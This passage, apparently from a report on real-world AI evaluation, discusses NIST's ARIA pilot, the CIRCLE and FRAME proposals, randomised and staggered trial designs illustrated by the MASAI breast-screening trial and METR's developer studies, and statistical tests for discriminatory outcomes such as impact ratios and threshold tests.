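In field testing, annotators gave the meal planner a score of 3.56 and testers gave it 2.03, for an average of 2.80. Its red-teaming score was 3.39. Model testing followed a script, so it had no tester score, and the annotators' score was 6.30. The overall score is therefore 6.30.

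| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The travel and television applications looked safer in the scripted test than they did with people, while the meal planner looked much riskier. To explain the meal planner's result, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have struggled with scripted prompts, or the script may not have resembled real use. If the script was unrealistic, the low field score may be fair, but if users missed problems, someone with coeliac disease might give a good rating to a recipe that contains wheat. A test should therefore record both what users think of a system and what experts find in the same conversations.

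Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have no margins of error and that the meal planner's high score came from a small sample. They warn against using the results to rank models and have yet to validate the index formally. NIST adds that the team decided only after testing which questions would count as evidence of which qualities. It plans to decide this while designing future evaluations.

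The scores also depend on how the analysts combine the numbers. The field testers' scores for the television application were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0 on five questions. The analysts used the median, 5.00. If they had used the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have fallen from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55, the red-teaming score.

In ARIA 0.1, NIST judged an application valid to the degree that its output met the requirements of its intended use. The pilot did not measure outcomes in the sense used here. The questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but that question does not appear in the published trees. Testers answered it straight after the session, so their answers could not show what they did later. The instructions also had testers use an application for every task, so there is no baseline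 for judging whether an application helped anyone plan a better meal. The pilot's main contribution is a way to keep different kinds of evidence together while letting readers see where an overall score came from.

NIST does not intend ARIA as a certificate. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number" is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. NIST has since added an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, listed under September 2026, which outlines the components of a pilot-style evaluation. In a report on monitoring AI systems after release, NIST (2026) describes repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

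### CIRCLE and FRAME

Two proposals from 2026 would track AI's effects further into everyday life. CIRCLE, the framework that distinguishes primary, secondary and tertiary effects, has six stages: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the stages with a chatbot for schools.

School leaders, teachers and the community first describe their hopes and worries, such as teachers and pupils letting the chatbot think for them. The evaluators then choose an observable sign of this worry, for instance how often a teacher checks whether a quiz written by the chatbot covers what pupils should learn. They run trials in a range of schools and compare the teachers' behaviour with chatbot transcripts and pupils' quiz results. They discuss the findings with the people involved, then continue to monitor the chatbot's use and its effects on learning.

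Schwartz and colleagues also want evaluators to recruit people who do not use AI, and to give their answers extra weight so that enthusiasts do not dominate the results. They admit that this is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many individual teams may lack the resources for it. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work out activities for field testing and red teaming under CIRCLE in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*.

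FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, is meant to spread the cost by running large trials for many organisations. Schwartz and Waters describe a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of remote participants would carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. The software would log whether participants used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also describe what happened, including any workarounds. Scripted chatbots would attempt the same tasks so researchers could see how much the results differ from those with people.

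Schwartz and Waters group FRAME's planned measures into six families:

1. who uses a system and how much;
2. how people work with it, including errors, rework and excessive reliance;
3. how well it serves different groups, such as people who use assistive technology;
4. early signs of harm;
5. its value to the organisation, including changes in speed, appeals and complaints;
6. longer-term effects on culture and society.

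They have not yet published exact formulas for these measures. Neither proposal includes trial results, so it is not yet known whether either would predict outcomes better than existing tests.

FRAME would also test systems outside the workplace. To protect private data, it would recreate an organisation's work in the sandbox, with nurses or civil servants as participants where necessary. This could reveal that nurses misread an alert, but not that nobody on the night shift is free to answer it. CIRCLE's classroom trials and later monitoring would come closer to outcome testing if the evaluators also had a suitable baseline.

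### What to measure

ARIA, CIRCLE and FRAME together suggest a list that goes well beyond accuracy. The table applies it to the invented benefits agency.

| Measure | What a tester could count at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Fraud stopped, money recovered, honest claims paid sooner |
| Harm | Honest people accused, weeks without payment, debts and evictions that followed |
| Distribution | Benefits and harms by district, language, disability and other relevant groups |
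| Errors that staff correct | False flags cleared, and how long this took |
| Errors that staff add | Correct flags dismissed, honest people accused without a flag |
| Workload | Staff hours spent on flags and appeals, claimants' hours spent finding documents |
| Access to appeal | Accused people who knew they could appeal, who did so and who won, and how long they waited |
| Effects on people who never use the system | Eligible people too afraid to apply, children of accused parents, charities that have to help |

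Testers should keep separate counts of the errors that staff correct and the errors they add. If caseworkers correct 50 errors and add 50, the total stays the same, and an agency that sees only the total might conclude that human review makes no difference. With separate counts, the agency would see both effects, and better training might reduce the added errors while preserving the corrections.

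Workload often goes unmeasured. Schwartz and Waters describe a field study of a workplace where generative AI was supposed to free up time. Instead, employees took on a wider range of tasks, and their work became more intense and fragmented. Narayanan has seen few attempts to work out what human oversight and appeals cost. A slightly more accurate model could be worse overall if its decisions are so hard to explain that appeals take twice as long. Some vendors promise full automation and, when errors appear, point to small print requiring that a human always make the final decision. In such cases, a comparison with the old system should include the hours staff spend checking.

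A test should measure access to appeal separately because a wrong decision does much more damage if nobody can reverse it. Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan mentions it as one of several cases in which people faced accusations, often based on flawed data, with no opportunity to appeal. The number of appeals alone is not a good measure of errors, since it may be low because the system works well or because claimants do not know their rights.

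People who never use an AI system may still gain or lose from it. When a court relies on a risk score to jail someone, the decision also affects that person's family and neighbourhood. Effects on others can be beneficial, as with vaccination. Narayanan cites a study which argued that, while COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, giving them to the most socially active people instead of the oldest could have saved far more lives. Testers who followed only the people vaccinated would have missed most of that benefit. Testers studying the benefits agency would have to look for people who had stopped applying, perhaps through a household survey, because the agency's records would not include them.

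A tester rarely has the money to measure everything on this list. For the sepsis alert, deaths, delays and needless antibiotics probably matter more than appeals, but leaving appeals out of a test of the benefits agency would be a serious mistake. Whether a system appears to succeed can therefore depend on which measures the tester chooses.

### Who chooses the measures

The organisation that runs a system often decides by default what to measure. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026 would help each organisation build an assessment around its own objectives. This suits a company that wants to know whether a product meets its needs. But if the benefits agency's only objective is to recover money, its test may not count the honest people the agency accuses.

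Technical staff sometimes end up choosing a system's goals, and Narayanan warns that they may pick whatever is easiest to compute. In organ transplants, the goal could be to save as many lives or years of life as possible, or to consider who deserves an organ more, for example by distinguishing a genetic disease from the effects of an avoidable lifestyle. Narayanan says that algorithms have favoured the first goal, and that this major change in medical ethics happened with little public debate. A tester who measured only years of life gained would build the same preference into the test.

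CIRCLE proposes asking affected people about their concerns before designing the test, through interviews, workshops or online exercises. At the benefits agency, evaluators would ask caseworkers, people whose claims succeeded, people the agency had wrongly accused and people who had decided not to apply. The wrongly accused might care most about how long they went without money, which a count of wrong accusations would not show. CIRCLE also brings participants back to discuss the results, since they may be able to explain a surprising figure. But the evaluators still decide whom to invite and which concerns to measure, so they should publish the concerns they left out and explain why.

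Asking people to rank their values in the abstract may not work. Narayanan draws on Charles Lindblom's 1959 paper *The Science of Muddling Through*, which argued that administrators discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. On this view, asking "How important is fairness compared with efficiency?" is less useful than offering a choice between two settings of the fraud model. One might recover £2 million a year and wrongly accuse 400 people, while the other recovers £1.5 million and wrongly accuses 150. Affected people may need to see early results like these before they can say what the final test should measure.

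Surveys can help weigh the harm of detention against the harm of crime. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan describes, asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a specified time in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk assessment could identify people dangerous enough to justify detention before trial. Narayanan acknowledges that such comparisons might produce different results with other questions or assumptions.

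Even after everyone has agreed on the measures, they may point in different directions. Greenberg and colleagues prove that measurement trees with the same structure and suitable scoring rules have what mathematicians call a partial ordering. System A counts as no riskier than system B only if

score of A at k ≤ score of B at k, for every point k in the tree

If one system wrongly accuses fewer people than another but takes up more staff time, neither is better on both measures. An analyst can still rank them by combining the scores into one number, but must then decide how many hours of staff time it is worth using to avoid one wrong accusation. Narayanan thinks the public should settle such conflicts of values through democratic politics, because scholars cannot settle them by argument. A tester can support that debate by publishing each measure separately, so that people who weigh them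 differently can still use the results.

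## How can a tester tell what the system caused?

Suppose that a hospital installs the sepsis alert, and over the next year deaths from sepsis fall from 12 to 9 in every thousand patients. The alert may have saved those lives. But the hospital may also have hired more night nurses, or the winter may have been mild, and deaths might have fallen without the software. To find out what the system caused, a tester needs to make a comparison:

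effect of the system = outcome with the system − outcome for the same people at the same time without it

Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, because the ward either has the alert or does not. Testers have to estimate the missing outcome from other patients, other hospitals or an earlier period, and these may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the system:

observed difference = effect of the system + difference that would have existed anyway

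Suppose deaths fell from 12 to 9 per thousand patients after the alert was introduced. If they would have fallen to 10 without it, the alert prevented only 1 death per thousand. A good test design keeps the tester from crediting the alert with the full drop of 3.

### Five designs

The table lists the main designs from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it assumes | What breaks it | When a deployed system allows it |
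|---|---|---|---|
| Individual randomisation: a lottery decides for each person | One person's group does not affect another person's outcome | Staff carry habits from one group to the other, or more people drop out of one group | The operator can switch the system on or off for each case |
| Randomisation by site: a lottery decides for each ward or office | There are enough sites for luck to even out | Sites are few, or staff and patients move between them | The system changes how a whole team works, and the operator has many sites |
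| Staggered introduction: sites start at different times | Early and late sites would otherwise have followed the same trend | Sites start early for a reason that also affects outcomes | The roll-out takes months or years |
| Matched sites: similar places without the system serve as the baseline | The tester has measured every important difference | Unrecorded differences, such as better management | Comparable organisations do without the system and share their records |
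| Before-and-after comparison at one site | Nothing else that matters has changed | New staff, rules, seasons or ways of counting | Nearly always, if someone kept good records beforehand |

A lottery ignores how ill patients are and how good their nurses are, so with enough people, the two groups will be nearly alike in all such respects, including those the tester never thought of. But a lottery cannot stop one group from influencing the other. Suppose the sepsis alert covers half the patients on a ward, chosen by lot. Nurses who come to rely on it might watch the other half less closely, and more of those patients would die. The alert would then look better than it is. Assigning whole wards by lot reduces this problem, but with only four wards, one excellent head nurse could determine the result, however many patients the wards treat.

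Organisations rarely switch on a new system everywhere on the same day, and a tester can make use of the delay. Ideally, the organisation draws lots for the order. If managers choose the order, the tester can still subtract the change at sites that are waiting, a method that economists call difference in differences:

effect = change at early sites − change at waiting sites over the same period

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applies this method to data from 718 firms, whose programmers started using AI tools at different times or not at all. Its estimates are right only if, without AI, the early adopters would have followed the same path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because legal approval, security checks and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with growth. But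 if firms that were about to expand bought AI first, the estimated effect of AI would include some of the expansion that would have happened anyway.

After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, their programmers added 30% more lines of code. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Colleagues took longer to review the new code and sent more of it back for revision. Anyone who counted only lines of code would have greatly overestimated the benefit to the firms.

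When an organisation already uses a system everywhere, the tester may have to look for similar organisations that don't use it. Hospitals can be similar in size, patients' ages and earlier death rates but still differ in ways nobody recorded. For example, the hospital that bought the alert might have an energetic director who also improved hygiene.

Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to run and the easiest to misread. If a hospital buys a sepsis alert after an unusually bad year, deaths will probably fall the next year anyway. The alert may also change which cases are diagnosed. Suppose doctors diagnosed 50 cases of sepsis in the year before, and 10 of those patients died, a death rate of 20%. With the alert, they diagnose 80 cases because they notice 30 more mild ones, and again 10 patients die. The death rate has fallen to 12.5%, but the alert has not saved anyone. The tester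 can avoid this mistake by counting deaths among all patients on the ward.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Breast screening suits individual randomisation because software can process each woman's images separately. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), but many countries have too few radiologists. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which images need a second reader.

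Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues ran the trial within Sweden's national screening programme. The Swedish Cancer Society, the Confederation of Regional Cancer Centres and government funds for clinical research paid for it. The software, Transpara 1.7.0, came from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which is not among the listed funders.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. Women learned about the trial from their screening invitations and could opt out. After a radiographer had taken a woman's images, the hospital's image archive assigned them at random to one of two groups. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group. The radiologists did know, but they could not choose which group's images to read, because each rolled a die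 before every session to decide.

In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scored 8 or higher. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. MASAI therefore compared two ways of organising the work, and radiologists made the decisions in both.

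The researchers had planned a safety check after 80,000 women. For the trial to continue, it had to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, the lowest rate they considered safe. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the other group, so the trial continued. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

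The trial had enrolled 105,934 women when recruitment ended in December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a 29% higher rate with AI. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, with almost no change in false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two studies without randomisation, a weaker design, in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%.

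### Why detection was not enough

Finding more cancers helps women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, which means they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never cause trouble, and treating those exposes women to surgery or radiation without benefit. About half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade, the more worrying type, and most of the other additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The expert panel takes this as a sign of real benefit. But harmful cancers caught early and cancers that would never have caused harm can look alike at screening, so the researchers had to wait to tell whether the additional detections helped.

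They waited to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that these make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and are aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. If AI-supported screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings. If the extra cancers the software finds are mostly harmless, or if a single reader misses dangerous ones, the number will stay the same or rise.

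A new version of the software can get better at flagging the cancers that screening finds without getting better at flagging interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 with the newer version 2.1 on past screening records. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A buyer who looked only at the figures for cancers found by screening would not have known that the improvement did not extend to interval cancers, which are more dangerous.

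*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports MASAI's main result. The table combines this result with the earlier findings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for further examination | 1,110 | 1,027 |
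| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, partly because AI would save radiologists time. The whole confidence interval lies below that limit, so AI-supported screening passed. But the confidence interval also includes no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

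The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. If interval cancers had been equally common in both groups, the additional detections would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%.

MASAI provides good evidence that this programme could nearly halve its reading work without a large increase in interval cancers. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer. All the readings took place at one unit, where most radiologists had more than five years' experience. A less experienced team might do worse with only one reader for most images.

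In ScreenTrustCAD, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the images to a conference of radiologists. This design identifies the cancers that AI adds, because the radiologists and the AI read the same images. But it cannot answer the main question, whether interval cancers became rarer, because it has no separate group of women screened without AI.

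### Programmers who thought they were faster

Asking users whether a system helps them is much quicker than running a trial. The research organisation METR, which evaluates AI systems, compared the two approaches. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a random draw decide whether they could use AI for it. The researchers calculated

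change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists one of 38%.

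The researchers relied on the programmers' own reports of how long each task took, and they had screen recordings of much of the work. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, which nobody gets to experience. A nurse who thinks the sepsis alert saves lives likewise can't see what would have happened to the same patients without it.

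On raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the tasks in that group happened to be slightly harder despite random assignment. The researchers used the programmers' earlier predictions to adjust for this, which produced the figure of 19%.

The result applies to experienced people working on familiar projects with the AI tools of early 2025. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 96 engineers at Google, estimated that engineers completed one set task about 21% faster with AI, though with a wide margin of error.

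METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had also held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. A participant in the first study had done the same, according to the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others.

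According to METR (2026), AI cut the time by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first study, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, the cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true gain was probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how large it was.

Users' own estimates are no substitute for an experiment. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers found public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.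 AI may well have made most of these workers faster, but the survey cannot show by how much.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so it did not need a group without AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This measures the gain from one model to the next, but not the gain over working without AI. A benefits agency that wants to know whether its fraud model is better than ordinary casework should therefore run the trial while caseworkers are still willing and able to work without the model.

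### Véliz's proposal

The philosopher Carissa Véliz would extend randomised trials to algorithms that decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. In *We Should Test AI the Way the FDA Tests Medicines*, Véliz (2021) argues that ordinary accuracy checks can mislead because predictions sometimes cause the outcomes they predict. If many employers use an algorithm that rejects someone, that person's unemployment does not show that the algorithm was right. Véliz suggests an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ensure that algorithms are tested enough before anyone uses them on the public.

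In Véliz's example, a tester divides job applicants into two groups. The algorithm scores everyone, but its scores affect hiring in only one group. People assess the other group themselves. If low-scoring applicants in the second group go on to do well, the algorithm is probably faulty.

This comparison can make the algorithm look worse than it is. Suppose the second group contains 400 applicants with low scores, and recruiters hire 50 of them, 40 of whom do well. This doesn't show that the algorithm underrates low-scoring applicants in general, because recruiters may have picked those 50 for strengths that the algorithm did not measure, and nobody knows how the other 350 would have done. It is safer to compare the two groups as a whole, including how well the new employees perform, how long they stay and whom each method turns away.

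Véliz also hopes trials would reveal whether an algorithm relies on causes or correlations. A trial can show what happens when an employer uses the algorithm, but not why its predictions succeed. At a firm that treats women badly, an algorithm that favours men might do well in a trial because the men it picks do stay longer.

### Cost, delay, consent and changing products

Randomised trials can be expensive, and METR expects its own to become more so because doing tasks without AI takes increasing extra effort. But a trial costs less when it uses existing records and appointments. MASAI took place during ordinary screening visits, used the hospital's image archive to assign women to groups and confirmed diagnoses through a cancer registry. The AI group also needed about 48,000 fewer readings, so part of the benefit came during the trial. A small office with 200 cases a year lacks these advantages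 and may have to settle for a staggered introduction shared with other offices.

Delay is a more serious objection. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared almost five years later. If the system is good, people go without it in the meantime. A planned safety check can at least reveal a serious problem early, and a staggered introduction lets some sites benefit while others provide the comparison. Skipping the trial is also risky, because faults may be discovered only after they have hurt people. Véliz gives the example of an algorithm at Michigan's unemployment agency that falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud.

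Some people will object to a lottery that decides how an institution treats them. In the MASAI trial, Sweden's ethics authority waived written consent, and women who opted out received standard care. This was easier to justify than it would be elsewhere, because a radiologist examined every woman's images in both groups. A benefits claimant who loses income because of a lottery has a stronger complaint. Véliz answers that institutions already use the public as guinea pigs when they deploy untested algorithms. That is a good argument for a trial when nobody knows which method is better, but whoever runs the trial must still tell claimants about it, let them appeal and stop if one group is clearly suffering.

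Products may also change before the results arrive. The METR participant who had held back tasks warned that it would be a mistake to cite the first study's result even three months later. MASAI kept the same software version throughout, so its result is clear but applies to a version that now has a successor. Testers can run the successor on stored images within weeks, but this cannot show whether it would change the number of interval cancers. To find out, a screening programme could assign women at random to the old or the new version, much as METR did with its two models. Alternatively, a tester could let the vendor update the software during the trial. The result would then reflect the service people received, though it would mix the effects of several versions.

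## How can a tester find unfair outcomes?

A trial can show that a system helps people on average without showing whom it harms. Suppose a new fraud model cuts a benefits agency's wrong accusations from 400 a year to 200, but 150 of the remaining 200 are against immigrants, who make up a fifth of claimants. Honest immigrants may then be worse off than before. To find such differences, testers can use paired testing, rate comparison or a test devised by the economist Gary Becker.

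### Paired testing

In paired testing, a tester submits two cases that differ in only one trait and checks whether the system treats them differently. For the fraud model, the tester might write 500 benefit claims and submit each one twice, once under a common English surname and once under a common Nigerian one. Suppose the model flags only the Nigerian version in 60 pairs and only the English version in 20. The Nigerian surname raises the chance of a flag by 8 percentage points (40 out of 500). Income, savings and housing cannot explain the gap, because they are identical within each pair.

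The journalists who added a bookshelf to a Retorio job video used the same method. Testers often vary the name, and *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models screening résumés favoured stereotypically male names.

Paired testing can miss discrimination that works through traits the tester did not change. Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam tried out in 2023, did not use nationality, so two applications that differed only in nationality would have received the same score. Yet its first version flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Tests with invented cases also usually cover only an output or a first decision, because an invented claimant can receive a flag but not a home visit.

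### Comparing selection rates

Rate comparison uses real cases. The tester divides one group's selection rate by another's:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group in question ÷ selection rate of the reference group

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US hiring guidelines, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. New York City's hiring-audit law also uses impact ratios.

A tester's results depend on which stage of the process they test. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff use a commercial search platform to draw up shortlists. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the shortlists were less equal.

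| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

Women and men had almost the same chance of being hired for jobs paying less than €15,000. A tester who looked only at overall hiring would have missed the gaps in better-paid and full-time work. By comparing the candidates with official labour statistics, Galdón-Clavell also found that the data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing rates within the agency would not have revealed this.

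A gap is harder to interpret when a group is small. Staff shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates and 11.89% of men, but the non-binary figure represents only 10 shortlistings from 285 entries. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed cut-offs such as four-fifths raise false alarms in small groups and overlook real gaps in large ones. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that take group size into account.

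The most serious weakness of rate comparison is that the groups may differ in ways that legitimately affect the decision. Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' skills or experience, so could not tell how much of the gap came from the platform, the staff or the candidates. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives an example from policing. If evasive drivers are more likely to carry drugs, and evasiveness is more common in one group but not recorded, a comparison of search rates may indicate discrimination where there is none.

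### Becker's outcome test

Becker proposed checking how often decisions prove right. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. For searches or fraud flags, which people want to avoid, a lower success rate, or hit rate, in one group instead suggests that officials act against its members on weaker evidence. The tester needs to know only how the decisions turned out, not everything the official knew.

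But Becker's outcome test can give the wrong answer. In both invented cases below, an agency flags anyone whose risk of fraud exceeds a threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: same standard** | | |
| Risks in the group | 5% or 75% | 5% or 25% |
| Threshold | 20% | 20% |
| Hit rate among those flagged | 75% | 25% |
| **Case 2: different standards** | | |
| Risks in the group | 30% or 50%, in equal numbers | 10% or 40% |
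| Threshold | 20% | 35% |
| Hit rate among those flagged | 40% | 40% |

In case 1, the agency applies the same rule to everyone, but Becker's outcome test indicates strong discrimination against group B. In case 2, the agency flags members of A on weaker evidence, but the test detects no discrimination because both groups have a hit rate of 40%. The agency flags everyone in A, so A's hit rate is the average of 30% and 50%, while in B it flags only the people with a 40% risk. This harms the members of A with a 30% risk, whom the agency would not have flagged under B's threshold.

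Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard affects people whose risk is close to the threshold, but a hit rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people so far above it that they would be caught under any standard.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a threshold test that tries to estimate the thresholds officers use when deciding whom to search. Their model assumes that an officer who stops a driver estimates the chance of finding contraband, such as drugs or weapons, and searches if that chance exceeds a threshold for drivers of that race. The statistician then looks for the thresholds and the spread of risks that best reproduce the recorded search and hit rates. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments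 in North Carolina.

| Driver | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Becker's outcome test indicated that the police discriminated against Asian drivers, but the threshold test estimated similar search thresholds for Asian and white drivers. In Raleigh, the two methods disagreed about which group the police discriminated against. Searches of black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which suggests bias against white drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%), which suggests the opposite. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the black drivers may have had contraband in plain view, which would have raised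 the hit rate.

The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions. For each group in each department, the model has to estimate three quantities (the average risk, the spread of risks and the threshold) from only two, the search rate and the hit rate. It makes up for the missing information by assuming that race and department affect the risks separately, in a fixed mathematical form. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the method takes considerable statistical skill to use.

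In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer an easier method that combines rate comparison with Becker's outcome test. It indicates discrimination only if officers search one group more often than another but find contraband less often when they do. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk increases. This was approximately true in data from lending, legal education, bail and policing.

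They then analysed 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The combined test indicated discrimination against black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. An inconclusive result leaves open whether an agency discriminates. The combined test would probably have been inconclusive in both invented cases above. That is the right result for case 1, but it misses the double standard in case 2.

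If an algorithm makes the decision and testers can see its scores, they can directly compare how often flags proved right in each group among people who scored just above the cut-off. If 30% of these flags are right in one group and 50% in the other, a flag at about the same score has a different chance of being right in each group, regardless of the outcomes for people with very high scores.

### When some outcomes stay hidden

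Becker's outcome test also requires knowing how decisions turned out, which is usually possible for only some of them. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a benefits agency finds errors mainly in the claims it investigates. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A judge who releases a defendant can find out whether that person returns for trial, but nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done.

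Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank approves 600, and 540 of them (90%) repay. If the bank had lent to everyone, the repayment rate could have been anywhere from 54% (none of the other 400 repay) to 94% (all of them do). A tester who wants to know whether the bank wrongly rejects one group more than another needs information about the 400 rejected applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that selection rates don't have this problem, because the bank knows whom it approved.

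One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes with a second model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this approach and calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people. But the second model also has to learn from people whose outcomes are known, so it may be wrong about the rest.

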